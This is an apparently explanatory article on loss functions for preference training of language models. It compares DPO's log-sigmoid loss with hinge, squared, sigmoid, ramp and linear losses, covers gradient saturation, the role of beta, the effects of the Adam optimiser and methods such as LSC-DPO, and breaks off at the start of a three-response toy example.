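# Linear and log-sigmoid losses for preference training: saturation, overfitting on small samples, and trade-offs

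## Preference pairs, margins and the loss applied to them

Preference training is a late stage in making a chat model, after the model has been trained to predict text and fine-tuned on sample answers. It uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, in which a person or another model has picked the better one. A loss function converts each pair into a number, and training adjusts the model's parameters to lower the average. The usual choice is the log-sigmoid loss of Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which gives large weight to pairs the model ranks wrongly and very little to pairs it already ranks well. A linear loss gives every pair the same weight, however well the model ranks it. The choice of loss affects how far the model drifts from its starting point, and it matters most when there are few pairs or some are mislabeled.

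### Rewards behind the preferences

A preference pair is a prompt x with two responses, the chosen one y⁺ and the rejected one y⁻. For example, *SLiC-HF* (Zhao, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) used 64,000 human preferences between summaries of Reddit posts.

Raters disagree, so a model of their choices has to deal in probabilities. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952. It gives each response a hidden reward r(x, y) and lets the chance of a preference depend only on the difference between two rewards:

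P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

Two responses with equal rewards are equally likely to be preferred. A response whose reward is higher by 2 is preferred with probability 88%, and one whose reward is higher by 4 with probability 98%. No finite gap makes the preference certain. Adding the same constant to the reward of every response to a prompt does not change these probabilities.

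Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the older method, uses this model in two steps. Developers fit a reward model to the pairs, and then train the language model to earn high reward from it, less a penalty for straying from a reference model, which is a frozen copy of the language model from before preference training. Writing π for the model in training and π_ref for the reference model, the second step maximises

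E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The KL divergence is the average of log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)], and both this average and the first one are taken over the model's own responses. This requires a lot of memory and computation. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, count four models that must be in memory at the same time, and the language model has to generate new text at every training step.

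### How DPO does without the reward model

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that the two steps collapse into one. Put both terms of the objective under a single average and it becomes the average of r − β log(π/π_ref), which is −β times the average of log [π / (π_ref · e^(r/β))]. The denominator does not sum to one over all responses, but dividing it by its sum, Z(x), turns it into a proper distribution:

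π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

For each prompt the objective now reads −β · KL(π ‖ π*) + β log Z(x). The last term does not depend on π, and a KL divergence reaches zero only when its two distributions coincide, so the best possible model is π* itself. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log [π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x).

Z(x) is a sum over every possible response and far too costly to compute. Bradley-Terry, however, needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and in the difference the Z terms cancel. What remains is β times the margin,

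m = [log π(y⁺|x) − log π(y⁻|x)] − [log π_ref(y⁺|x) − log π_ref(y⁻|x)].

The scaled margin is z = β·m. *LSC-DPO* (Qu, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses the same two symbols. Bradley-Terry assigns probability σ(z) to the rater's actual choice, so maximum likelihood gives the log-sigmoid loss, −log σ(z) = log(1 + e^(−z)), averaged over the pairs. Training needs no reward model and no sampling.

The margin measures change from the reference model, so it is zero for every pair when training starts. A pair can have a positive margin even though the trained model still gives the rejected response a higher probability than the chosen one. If the rejected response's log-probability was 5 nats (units of natural logarithm) higher under the reference model, a margin of 3 leaves it 2 nats higher under the trained model. The margin can also grow while the chosen response becomes less likely, if the log-probability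 of the rejected response falls faster.

The derivation depends less on the Bradley-Terry model than it seems to. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, proved that DPO and RLHF share an optimum even when raters do not follow the model, provided that the reward-fitting loss has a minimiser. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, extended this result to other losses, again for global minimisers. Neither proof applies to a linear loss, because it has no global minimiser.

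In the derivation, beta sets how heavily the objective penalises drift from the reference model. Under the formula for π*, a reward gap of 1 multiplies the odds between two responses by e^(1/β), which is about 22,000 at β = 0.1 and 7.4 at β = 0.5. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.5 for summarisation and 0.1 by default elsewhere. In the loss, beta multiplies the margin. For the model to assign 95% probability to a label, z must reach 2.94, which takes a margin of 29 nats at β = 0.1 but only 6 at β = 0.5. A larger beta therefore lets the model fit the same preferences with less drift.

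### One form for many losses

The same change of variables works with any function ℓ in place of the log-sigmoid, and the training objective is then the average of ℓ(z) over the pairs. Tang and colleagues take candidates for ℓ from binary classification, where the same functions score how firmly a classifier puts an example on the correct side. They require ℓ to be convex and to slope downwards at z = 0, so that training starts in the right direction.

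The chain rule gives the gradient for one pair:

∇ℓ(z) = −w(z) · ∇z, with w(z) = −ℓ′(z) and ∇z = β · [∇log π(y⁺|x) − ∇log π(y⁻|x)].

The reference terms drop out of ∇z because the reference model is frozen. For a given model and pair, ∇z is the same for every loss and points towards a higher log-probability for the chosen response and a lower one for the rejected response. Losses differ only in the gradient weight w(z), which scales the pair's update and reverses its direction when negative. Wang and colleagues write the update of every post-training method as a coefficient times the gradient of a log-probability. Here that coefficient is β·w(z) for the chosen response and −β·w(z) for the rejected one, while ordinary supervised fine-tuning gives every token a coefficient of 1.

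For the log-sigmoid loss, the weight is σ(−z). This matches the main text of the DPO paper, but the paper's appendix swaps the two responses and gives the weight as σ(z).

| Loss | ℓ(z) | Gradient weight w(z) | Lower bound | Finite minimiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-sigmoid | log(1 + e^(−z)) | σ(−z) | 0, never reached | none |
| Hinge | max(0, 1 − z) | 1 below z = 1, 0 above | 0 | every z ≥ 1 |
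| Squared | (z − 1)² | 2(1 − z) | 0 | z = 1 |
| Sigmoid | σ(−z) | σ(z)·σ(−z) | 0, never reached | none |
| Ramp | max(0, min(1, ½ − z/2)) | ½ between z = −1 and 1, 0 outside | 0 | every z ≥ 1 |
| Linear | −z | 1 | none | none |

Zhao and colleagues introduced the hinge loss without a reference model in the margin. Their version penalizes any gap smaller than δ between the two log-probabilities (they set δ to 1) and adds a separate term that rewards the model for reproducing a target text. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) credits the version with a reference model to Liu and colleagues (2023).

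Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proposed the squared loss, under the name IPO, to address overfitting. They wrote it on the unscaled margin as (m − 1/(2τ))², where τ is the strength of regularisation. Setting β = 2τ gives (z − 1)²/β², which is the tabulated loss up to a constant factor. At β = 0.1, the target for the unscaled margin m is 10 nats.

Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025) dropped the convexity requirement in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* and trained language models with the sigmoid and ramp losses. The linear loss predates all this work on language models. Van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson (2015) studied it for classification, as 1 − z, in *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise*. They called it the unhinged loss because it is the hinge loss without the clamp at zero, so the two have identical gradients below z = 1.

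Methods also differ in how they compute the margin. *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL* classifies them by their loss and by the base policy they measure log-probabilities against. DPO and IPO use the reference model as the base policy, while SLiC-HF and SimPO don't use one. SimPO also divides each log-probability by the length of the response, so its margins are not on the same scale as m.

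The shared form does not cover every method. Gaikwad (2025), in *When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?*, ran 33 methods through an algorithm that tries to reduce each to a canonical form. Ten of them, including DPO, reduced to the same form, and eight could not be reduced. One of the eight is GRPO, which normalises rewards within a batch, so a pair's weight can depend on the other responses in the batch. PPO, the usual algorithm for RLHF, does not compare pairs in its policy update. Gaikwad's test compares only which response each method ends up preferring, so two methods can count as equivalent and still have different gradient weights. For example, it puts DPO in the same class as cDPO and rDPO, two variants that change the loss to allow for wrong labels.

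### Names that invite confusion

The log-sigmoid loss and the sigmoid loss differ by a logarithm, which changes how they treat badly ranked pairs. At z = 4 their gradient weights are almost equal, 0.0180 and 0.0177. At z = −4 the log-sigmoid weight is 0.98, close to its maximum, while the sigmoid weight is still 0.0177. The log-sigmoid loss is flat only for pairs that the model ranks well, but the sigmoid loss is also flat for pairs that it ranks very wrongly. Those pairs therefore have almost no influence on training with the sigmoid loss, which is harmful if their labels are right and useful if they are wrong. The two losses can be confused because σ(−z) is both the value of the sigmoid loss and the gradient weight of the log-sigmoid loss.

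"Linear" is more ambiguous, because it can describe either the loss or its weight. A linear loss is a straight line in z, so its weight is constant. The squared loss has a linear weight, 2(1 − z), which falls as z grows, reaches zero at the target and turns negative beyond it. A linear loss therefore keeps pushing the margin up however large it gets, whereas the squared loss pulls it back once it passes the target. Gaikwad describes IPO as encouraging the margin to exceed a fixed target, which is only partly right because IPO uses the squared loss.

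These differences appear only after the first step. At that step every pair has z = 0, so each loss weights all pairs equally, and the gradients differ only by a constant factor (½ for log-sigmoid, 2 for squared, 1 for linear). Tang and colleagues describe the next stage with a Taylor expansion around z = 0, in which the first-order term enlarges the margins and the second-order term keeps the model near the reference by penalising their squares. The strength of this regularisation is β times the ratio |ℓ″(0)/ℓ′(0)|, which is 1 for the squared loss and ½ for the log-sigmoid loss. Near the start, a log-sigmoid loss therefore needs twice the β of a squared loss for the same regularisation. A linear loss has a ratio of zero, so it provides no such regularisation at any β, and changing β only rescales the gradient.

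Comparing losses at one shared β can therefore mislead. Tang and colleagues tested several losses on a summarisation task. When an 11-billion-parameter preference model judged the results, the squared loss did best near β = 1, while most others did best near β = 10. When a prompted PaLM-2 model was the judge, all of the losses did best between 0.1 and 1, so the predicted difference in the best β does not always appear.

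### One pair, six losses

Take a pair for which the reference model gives the chosen response a log-probability of −120 and the rejected response −115. Both are long texts, so both numbers are large, and the reference model prefers the wrong one by 5 nats. After some training the model gives them −124 and −134. Its gap is now 10 in favour of the chosen response, and

m = 10 − (−5) = 15, so z = 0.1 × 15 = 1.5.

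The implied probability that a rater prefers the chosen response is σ(1.5), or 82%. However, the chosen response's log-probability has fallen by 4 nats, which makes the response about 55 times less likely.

If training on other pairs had instead moved this pair's log-probabilities in the wrong direction, to −150 and −105, the gap would be −45, the margin −40 and z = −4. Each cell below gives the loss and then its gradient weight.

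| Loss | Wrong way, z = −4 | Start, z = 0 | After training, z = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-sigmoid | 4.02; 0.98 | 0.69; 0.50 | 0.20; 0.18 |
| Hinge | 5; 1 | 1; 1 | 0; 0 |
| Squared | 25; 10 | 1; 2 | 0.25; −1 |
| Sigmoid | 0.98; 0.02 | 0.50; 0.25 | 0.18; 0.15 |
| Ramp | 1; 0 | 0.50; 0.50 | 0; 0 |
| Linear | 4; 1 | 0; 1 | −1.5; 1 |

At z = 1.5, the hinge and ramp losses have zero gradient, and the squared loss pushes the margin back down towards 10 nats. The log-sigmoid and linear losses still push the margin up. The log-sigmoid gradient is a little over a third of its initial size, while the linear gradient is the same as on the first step. On the misranked pair, the log-sigmoid and linear losses have nearly the same value and gradient.

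## How the log-sigmoid loss saturates

The fall of the log-sigmoid weight in the worked example is called saturation. Differentiating the loss gives its exact course:

w(z) = −ℓ′(z) = e^(−z) / (1 + e^(−z)) = σ(−z).

Because σ(−z) = 1 − σ(z), the weight equals the model's implied probability that a rater would have picked the other response. A pair therefore gets less weight as the model assigns its label a higher probability.

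| z | Implied probability of the label | Gradient weight | Margin m at β = 0.1 | Margin m at β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.7% | 0.993 | −50 | −500 |
| −2 | 12% | 0.88 | −20 | −200 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.27 | 10 | 100 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.12 | 20 | 200 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.047 | 30 | 300 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.0067 | 50 | 500 |

*Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) derives the slope of the weight as −σ(z)σ(−z). The weight falls fastest at z = 0, at a rate of 0.25 per unit of z. Above about z = 3, the weight is close to e^(−z), so each further unit of z reduces it by nearly two thirds.

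### Margins grow slowly but never stop

A gradient step with learning rate λ moves the parameters by λ·w(z)·∇z, which raises z by about λ‖∇z‖²·w(z). Write k for λ‖∇z‖², treat it as constant for now, and let t count the steps. Then dz/dt = kσ(−z), which rearranges to (1 + e^z) dz = k dt. Integrating from z = 0 gives

z + e^z = kt + 1.

If the weight had stayed at its starting value of ½, z would simply be kt/2. The table compares the training each case needs.

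| To reach | kt with the log-sigmoid weight | kt with a constant weight of ½ |
|---|---|---|
| z = 1 | 2.7 | 2 |
| z = 2 | 8.4 | 4 |
| z = 5 | 152 | 10 |
| z = 10 | 22,035 | 20 |

Reaching z = 2 takes only about twice as long as it would without saturation, but reaching z = 5 takes 15 times as long. From there on, z is close to log(kt), so doubling the length of a run adds about 0.69 to z, however long the run already was. The gradient never reaches zero, however large the margin, which matters on small datasets, where a model can often raise every margin together.

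The same logarithm appears in the theory of linear classifiers. *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification* (Fan and Szepesvári, 2026) restates a 2018 result by Soudry and colleagues for gradient descent on separable data, meaning data that the classifier can get entirely right. In this setting, the distance the parameters travel grows only with the logarithm of the accumulated step size. Language models differ from linear classifiers in that k is far from constant, because ‖∇z‖ changes as the parameters change.

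### Beta sets the raw margin

A smaller β delays saturation because z = β·m. Dividing β by ten means the margin must be ten times as large before the weight falls to the same level.

Beta also multiplies the gradient, since the slope of the loss with respect to m is −βσ(−βm). Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, separates the two roles with a simple model of when training stalls. Suppose updates become negligible once βσ(−βm) drops below some tolerance τ. Solving for the margin gives

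m* = (1/β) · log(β/τ − 1), for β > 2τ.

If β is below 2τ, the gradient is under the tolerance from the first step and the model hardly moves. The stalling margin peaks at β ≈ 4.6τ and shrinks for larger β. Kruzhilov found this rise and fall when training Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, by plain gradient descent on the HelpSteer3 preference dataset. The KL divergence from the reference model ended at 0.83 nats per token with β = 0.002 but only 0.54 with β = 0.01, and it barely changed when β was very small. With the fitted tolerance of about 0.0006, the weight at the stalling point, τ/β, is 0.3 for β = 0.002 and 0.006 for β = 0.1. Runs with a tiny β therefore stall long before the loss saturates, because the factor β has already made the gradient small.

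Dividing the loss by β removes the leading factor of β from the gradient. The stalling margin then scales as 1/β, with no dead zone or peak. As β goes to zero, the divided loss (minus a constant) approaches −m/2, so the log-sigmoid loss becomes a linear loss, which never saturates.

Because the loss depends only on z, it does not reliably indicate how far the model has drifted. Kruzhilov trained Qwen3-4B on UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI-rated answers, once with β = 0.01 and once with β = 0.02 and half the learning rate. The two runs had nearly identical validation losses, but their KL divergences differed by a factor of about 3 and their win rates on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark differed by about 14 percentage points.

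Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ξ-DPO*, describe β as a hidden filter on the data. They studied SimPO, which uses a large β because its per-token gaps are small. Ignoring SimPO's target margin, a pair with a gap of 0.5 has z = 2.5 and a slope βσ(−z) of 0.38 at β = 5. At β = 10, its z is 5 and its slope is only 0.07, so the pair contributes little to training. For a misranked pair with a gap of −0.5, the same change in β raises the slope from 4.6 to 9.9. Raising β strengthens the gradient of every pair with z below about 1.28 and weakens it for every pair above that point.

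Fan and colleagues use this to explain a result from β-DPO, an earlier method that adapts β to the data. As β rose from 0.1 to 0.5, win rates fell from 43% to 33% on pairs with small gaps and rose from 7% to 31% on pairs with large gaps. They argue that a large β concentrates training on the badly misranked pairs in the large-gap data and reduces the influence of the well-ranked ones. This explanation is consistent with the results, but win rates alone cannot show which pairs produced the change.

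### What Adam cancels

The steps described so far are those of plain gradient descent, but most language models are trained with Adam, which divides a running average of each parameter's gradient by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient, plus a small constant ε (10⁻⁸ by default in PyTorch). Halving every gradient halves both the numerator and the root, so the step stays the same size until the root is small enough for ε to matter.

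Kruzhilov works this out for the factor β, and the same algebra applies to any factor that all pairs share. In a run of Qwen3-4B on UltraFeedback, Adam's ε would have halved the first steps only at a β of about 6.5 × 10⁻⁷. At β = 0.1, the gradients could therefore shrink about 150,000-fold before ε halved the steps. If every pair in the data had z = 3, and so a weight a tenth of its starting value, Adam could still take steps of nearly the original size.

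With such steps, margins can grow much faster than logarithmically. Fan and Szepesvári analysed full-batch Adam with a decaying learning rate on separable linear classification. Adam's steps depend mainly on the signs of the gradients until the average gradient weight falls to about ε, which for a single pair happens near z = 18. The steps then become proportional to the gradient, and slow logarithmic growth begins. *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* (2024) likewise proved that Adam nears its limiting classifier in polynomial time. These results are for linear models, and batching matters even there. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) constructs datasets on which Adam converges to a different classifier when it uses one example per step.

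In practice the cancellation is also incomplete. At the usual decay rate of 0.999, Adam averages squared gradients over about a thousand steps, and many preference-training runs are shorter than that. While the gradient weights are falling, the denominator in Adam's update still reflects earlier, larger gradients, so the steps shrink somewhat.

### What Adam leaves alone

Saturation also changes the relative weight of pairs within a batch. Suppose a batch of 64 pairs has 60 at z = 3 and four at z = −1. Each of the 60 has a weight of 0.047 and each of the four has a weight of 0.73, so the four misranked pairs carry slightly more total weight than the other 60. A linear loss would weight every pair equally, giving the 60 pairs fifteen times the total weight of the four. Adam cannot restore that equal weighting, because it receives and rescales only the combined gradient of the batch.

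It is unclear whether this emphasis on misranked pairs helps. Angelica Chen and colleagues found in 2024 that DPO rarely corrects the pairs a model misranks, even though its gradient gives them more weight. One possible reason is that the weight depends on the margin, which can be large while the ranking is still wrong. If the reference model prefers the rejected response by 30 nats, the weight at β = 0.1 has dropped to 0.047 by the time the ranking flips.

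Because of that finding, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) shifted weight away from misranked pairs in *FocalPO*. Their loss multiplies −log p by p^γ, where p = σ(z) and γ = 0.05. They tested it on AlpacaEval 2, where a judge model compares answers to 805 prompts with those of GPT-4 Turbo, and the length-controlled win rate corrects for the judge's bias towards long answers. By that measure, FocalPO scored 54.7% against 48.2% for DPO on Llama-3-Instruct 8B, and 22.5% against 20.6% on Mistral-Base 7B. A variant that instead multiplied the loss by 1 − p, which shifts weight towards misranked pairs, did worse than DPO.

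However, the two variants change DPO's weighting by very different amounts. Under DPO, a pair at z = −1 has 2.7 times the weight of a pair at z = 1. The ratio is 2.5 under FocalPO and 5.9 under the other variant. The experiment is therefore decent evidence against emphasizing misranked pairs more than DPO does, but weaker evidence for emphasizing them less. FocalPO's gain of 6.5 points is also surprisingly large for such a small change in weighting. Fan and colleagues list 51.9% for DPO with the same Llama model and dataset, and using that figure as the baseline would cut the gain by more than half.

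### LSC-DPO: holding the weight near a target

Qu and colleagues regard the falling weight as a problem, and their method counters it by adjusting β during training. At step k, LSC-DPO computes the average margin m_k of the batch and updates

β_(k+1) = β_k · exp[−η(β_k·m_k − z*)],

where z* is the desired scaled margin and η sets how fast β reacts. If the average z is above z*, β falls, which lowers z and raises the weight. The adjustment starts only after the weight, computed from the batch's average margin, has fallen to a threshold between 0.40 and 0.45.

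The rule leaves β unchanged when β = z*/m. Each step multiplies a small error in log β by 1 − ηz*, so the error dies out if 0 < ηz* < 2, whatever the margin. With η = 0.1 and z* = 0.4, each step removes 4% of the error. Qu and colleagues tested the limit experimentally with z* = 0.4. The weight fluctuated widely at η = 5, exactly on the boundary, and failed to follow the target at η = 8. The condition applies to the control of β for a given sequence of margins and does not guarantee that the model's training converges.

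For the main test, they fine-tuned Llama3-8B and Qwen3-8B on sample conversations, then trained each for one pass over UltraFeedback with AdamW (a variant of Adam), batches of 128 and a starting β of 0.01. Length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 were higher with LSC-DPO than with DPO, at 22.7% versus 19.2% for Llama and 22.1% versus 17.2% for Qwen. On MT-Bench, which grades conversations from 1 to 10, the gains were 0.3 and 0.2 points. Average scores over six tests of knowledge and reasoning stayed within 0.2 points of DPO's. On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, LSC-DPO beat DPO and two other methods that adjust β.

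Preset schedules for β scored lower than LSC-DPO. Qu and colleagues gave the schedules the same first and last β as LSC-DPO and varied only the path between them. On Llama, the linear schedule scored 19.7%, the exponential 20.3% and the cosine 19.1%. This suggests that adjusting β according to the margin matters, though LSC-DPO leads the best schedule by only 2.4 points and each score has a standard error of 1.0 to 1.2 points.

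The choice of target mattered more than any of these comparisons. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Target z* | Target weight | Llama3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.450 | 4.3% | 18.6% |
| 0.30 | 0.426 | 14.7% | 21.1% |
| 0.35 | 0.413 | 20.9% | 22.1% |
| 0.40 | 0.401 | 22.7% | 18.9% |
| 0.50 | 0.378 | 20.7% | 17.8% |
| 0.70 | 0.332 | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| DPO, fixed β | 0.343 (Llama) and 0.379 (Qwen) at the end | 19.2% | 17.2% |

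The headline gains use the best target for each model, and both shrink to 1.7 points if the two models swap targets. Qu and colleagues had already narrowed the range of targets to between 0.35 and 0.45 on separate data, but much of the reported improvement comes from the final choice within that range.

The starting β had a large effect too. DPO's win rate on Llama fell from 19.2% at β = 0.01 to 8.7% at β = 0.1 and 6.6% at β = 0.8. LSC-DPO's fell less, from 22.7% to 19.1% and 15.2%. A larger starting β makes the weight drop sooner, so less weight accumulates early in training. Qu and colleagues added up the shortfall relative to the β = 0.01 run and raised the target weight for the remaining steps to compensate. At a starting β of 0.3, this raised the win rate from 15.3% to 20.4%. But restoring the weight also means lowering β further, so the test does not separate the benefit of a higher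 weight from that of a weaker constraint to stay close to the reference model.

These win rates depend on the benchmark. When Qu and colleagues regraded published Llama3-8B models with GPT-4.1 on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts, every preference-trained model scored below the one that had only been fine-tuned on sample answers (16.3% for DPO, against 26.4% for the fine-tuned model). They did not report a score for LSC-DPO on this benchmark.

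### How saturated was DPO to begin with?

LSC-DPO is based on the idea that ordinary DPO loses its training signal, but Qu and colleagues' diagnostics on Llama3-8B give this only modest support. They logged the curvature factor σ(z)σ(−z), which is 0.25 at z = 0 and falls as z grows. For DPO it averaged 0.2499 over the first 83 steps and 0.237 over the rest of the run. A value of 0.237 corresponds to a z of roughly 0.46 and a weight σ(−z) near 0.39, about a fifth below the starting value. This conversion is approximate because it treats an average over many steps as a single value. Even the final weight of 0.343 is far above the near-zero weights at z = 5.

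Meanwhile, the gradient norm tripled, from about 30 to 90. The weight had fallen, so the rest of the gradient must have grown almost fourfold. Kruzhilov also reports rising gradient norms in several small-β runs, and attributes them to the margin becoming more sensitive to the parameters as the model moves. The simple growth formula leaves out this change in k, which here outweighed saturation. LSC-DPO's gradient norm was lower than DPO's, at 73, so its advantage is very unlikely to come from restoring a vanishing gradient. It more likely comes from the lower β, which makes the weights of different pairs more equal and lets the model move further from the reference.

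An average z can still hide saturation in part of the data. If half the pairs were at z = 3 and half at z = −2.1, the average would be about 0.45, yet the first half would have almost stopped contributing. Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, partly avoid this problem by computing the weight for each held-out pair before averaging. Over the first 4,500 training examples, DPO's mean weight fell by 44% to 68% on two models of about half a billion parameters, but by 4% to 21% on two 7-billion-parameter models. How much DPO saturates clearly depends on the model and data, and the larger models saturated less in these tests.

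Mouiche and Bahi also describe a drawback of saturation. The same weight multiplies the push on both responses, so if z has risen mainly because the rejected response became very unlikely, the chosen response loses its upward push too. Their method weakens the contribution of rejected responses that are already improbable. On the 410-million-parameter model Pythia, the chosen response's log-probability fell by 11.9 nats under DPO but rose by 1.2 nats under their method. Since the method also directly reduces the downward push on rejected responses, the result does not show how much of the improvement came from delaying saturation.

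### The case for letting the weight fall

Because of saturation, pairs that the model has already learned have little effect on each update. Pushing their margins higher would change the model without correcting a ranking, and would use up part of the update that could have gone to pairs still ranked wrongly. Saturation also lets margins settle when raters disagree. If 80% of raters prefer one response, the upward push 0.8·σ(−z) balances the downward push 0.2·σ(z) at a margin of z ≈ 1.39, where the implied probability is 80%. With a constant weight, the upward push would always be larger and the margin would keep growing.

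The sweep of LSC-DPO targets fits this view. Llama3-8B scored 4.3% when the average weight was held at 0.45, close to the constant weight of a linear loss, down from 6.8% before preference training. Qwen3-8B scored 18.6% at that setting, so it does not harm every model, but neither model scored highest there.

Fan and colleagues test more directly whether pairs the model has already learned need any further gradient. Their loss is the squared distance to a target gap, modified so that pairs beyond the target have almost no gradient. Llama-3-Instruct 8B trained with this loss scored 57.5% on AlpacaEval 2, and making the gradient exactly zero beyond the target only lowered the score to 57.2%. Both scores are above the 55.6% they list for SimPO, whose log-sigmoid loss has a gradient that never reaches zero. When they removed the modification, so that the squared loss pulled large gaps back to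 the target, the score fell to 21.7%. They did not try a version that kept increasing the gaps at full strength, as a linear loss would, and some researchers working on image models argue that refinement should continue for longer.

Reward models commonly use the same loss on differences between scores. Li, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *APLOT*, argue that this loss overfits easy pairs and separates similar responses too little, and that the weight should fall at different points for different pairs. They subtract a margin μ from the score difference s, which changes the weight to σ(μ − s) and keeps it at ½ or above until s exceeds μ. Pairs with similar texts and close scores get a larger μ, so they saturate later than easy pairs.

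## What a linear loss does to the model

A linear loss never saturates. Averaged over the training pairs, its gradient is

∇L = −β · [average of ∇log π(y⁺|x) − average of ∇log π(y⁻|x)].

Each training step pushes up the log-probability of the chosen responses and pushes down that of the rejected ones. Every pair has a weight of 1 throughout training, however well or badly the model ranks it. Pairs can still differ in influence because their gradients differ in size. For example, long responses tend to have larger gradients than short ones because a response's log-probability is a sum over its tokens.

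This gradient applies ordinary supervised fine-tuning to the chosen response and the same update with its sign reversed to the rejected one. A log-probability cannot rise above zero, so a chosen response that starts at −120 nats can add at most 120 nats to its margin. After that, the loss can fall only by making the rejected response less likely, which can continue indefinitely because its log-probability has no lower bound.

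The linear loss depends only on the sum of the margins, so if a single rejected response's probability approaches zero, the loss approaches minus infinity even if other pairs get worse. For example, two pairs with margins of 30 and −10 have the same average linear loss as two pairs with margins of 10 each, but at β = 0.1 their average log-sigmoid loss is 0.68, compared with 0.31 for the even pairs.

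### Beta and the reference model drop out

With a linear loss, β multiplies the whole gradient and appears nowhere else in it. Doubling β has the same effect as doubling the learning rate under plain gradient descent, and almost no effect under Adam. DPO behaves this way only on its first step, when every pair has a weight of ½. Kruzhilov measured the average gradient per parameter on that step for β from 0.0005 to 0.01 and found it proportional to β to within about 2%. As DPO's margins grow, β also begins to change how much weight each pair gets. A linear loss always weights pairs independently of β, so β matters only if the objective contains another term to balance against the loss.

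To see what happens to the reference model, write the loss for one pair in full:

−z = −β[log π(y⁺|x) − log π(y⁻|x)] + β[log π_ref(y⁺|x) − log π_ref(y⁻|x)].

The second bracket is a fixed number for each pair, so it contributes nothing to the gradient. DPO's ∇z has no reference terms either, but the reference model still affects DPO's gradient through the weight σ(−z). In the earlier worked example, the trained model favoured the chosen response by 10 nats and the reference model favoured the rejected one by 5, which made z = 1.5 and the DPO weight 0.18. If the reference model had rated the two responses equally, z would have been 1.0 and the DPO weight 0.27. The linear loss has a weight of 1 in both cases.

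Replacing the reference model therefore shifts the reported linear loss by a constant and does not change training, so the training program does not need to load a reference model. Training still depends on the starting model, but no part of the loss grows as the model moves away from it.

A linear loss also makes no use of the pairing between responses. Its gradient is the difference between an average over chosen responses and an average over rejected ones, so it would be the same if the data came as two unmatched lists, each response with its prompt. DPO uses the pairing, because the weight on a chosen response depends on the probability the model assigns to the particular response it was compared with.

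### DPO starts out almost linear

The linear loss is also a part of the log-sigmoid loss. Taking a factor of e^(−z/2) out of the logarithm gives an exact split:

log(1 + e^(−z)) = −z/2 + log(e^(z/2) + e^(−z/2)).

The first term is half a linear loss. The second has the same value at z and −z and is lowest at z = 0, where the margin matches the reference model's, so it penalizes moving the margin away from the reference in either direction. As z grows, the slope of this penalty approaches ½ and cancels the constant push of the linear term, so the loss saturates. For very negative z, the two terms push the same way, and the total weight approaches 1.

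Near z = 0 the penalty is small. Expanding it in powers of z gives

−log σ(z) = log 2 − z/2 + z²/8 − z⁴/192 + …

and, for the gradient weight,

w(z) = ½ − z/4 + z³/48 − …

Which meaning of "linear" applies depends on how many terms of the weight's expansion we keep. Keeping only the ½ gives a constant weight and a linear loss. Keeping ½ − z/4, as *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) does in one of its proofs, gives a linear weight and a quadratic loss. That loss equals (z − 2)²/8 plus a constant, so its target is z = 2. Tang and colleagues likewise point out that the smooth losses in their family all resemble IPO close to the reference model. The linear loss is the exception because it has no second-order term.

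| z | Exact DPO weight | Constant approximation | Linear-weight approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| −1 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.50 | −0.50 |

Kruzhilov proves that the constant approximation is off by at most |z|/4. The error is therefore guaranteed to be no more than a tenth of the starting weight when z is between −0.2 and 0.2. That range covers margins of up to 2 nats at β = 0.1, 20 nats at β = 0.01 and 200 nats at β = 0.001. So DPO is close to a linear loss early in any run, and stays close for much longer when β is very small.

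Real runs often leave this range. In the LSC-DPO experiments, the Llama3-8B run with DPO at β = 0.01 ended with a weight of 0.343, almost a third below its starting value. Higher-order terms help only for |z| below π, where the series converges. Beyond that, adding terms eventually makes the approximation worse. The hinge loss is exactly linear up to z = 1, so an expansion around zero cannot show that its gradient drops abruptly to zero there.

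Raising β moves DPO from treating all pairs equally, as it does in the linear small-β limit, towards training only on pairs that have moved the wrong way, meaning their margin m has become negative. As β goes to infinity, the DPO loss divided by β approaches max(0, −m), a hinge at zero margin.

Kruzhilov also trained Qwen3-4B on HelpSteer3 using Adam and the linear loss −m/2, which corresponds to β = 0. These runs were less stable than any with a positive β. Along with the runs at β = 0.002, they had the largest gradients and the lowest loss on held-out pairs, scored by −log σ(m) so that different values of β could be compared. The low held-out loss favours the linear loss, at least over a short run. It is little evidence of the quality of the answers, though, because Kruzhilov tested generated text only at β = 0.01 and 0.02.

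### Three responses, step by step

A tiny model makes the difference in growth visible. Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, A, B and C, and the model's only parameters are three numbers a, b and c, called logits. A softmax turns them into probabilities:

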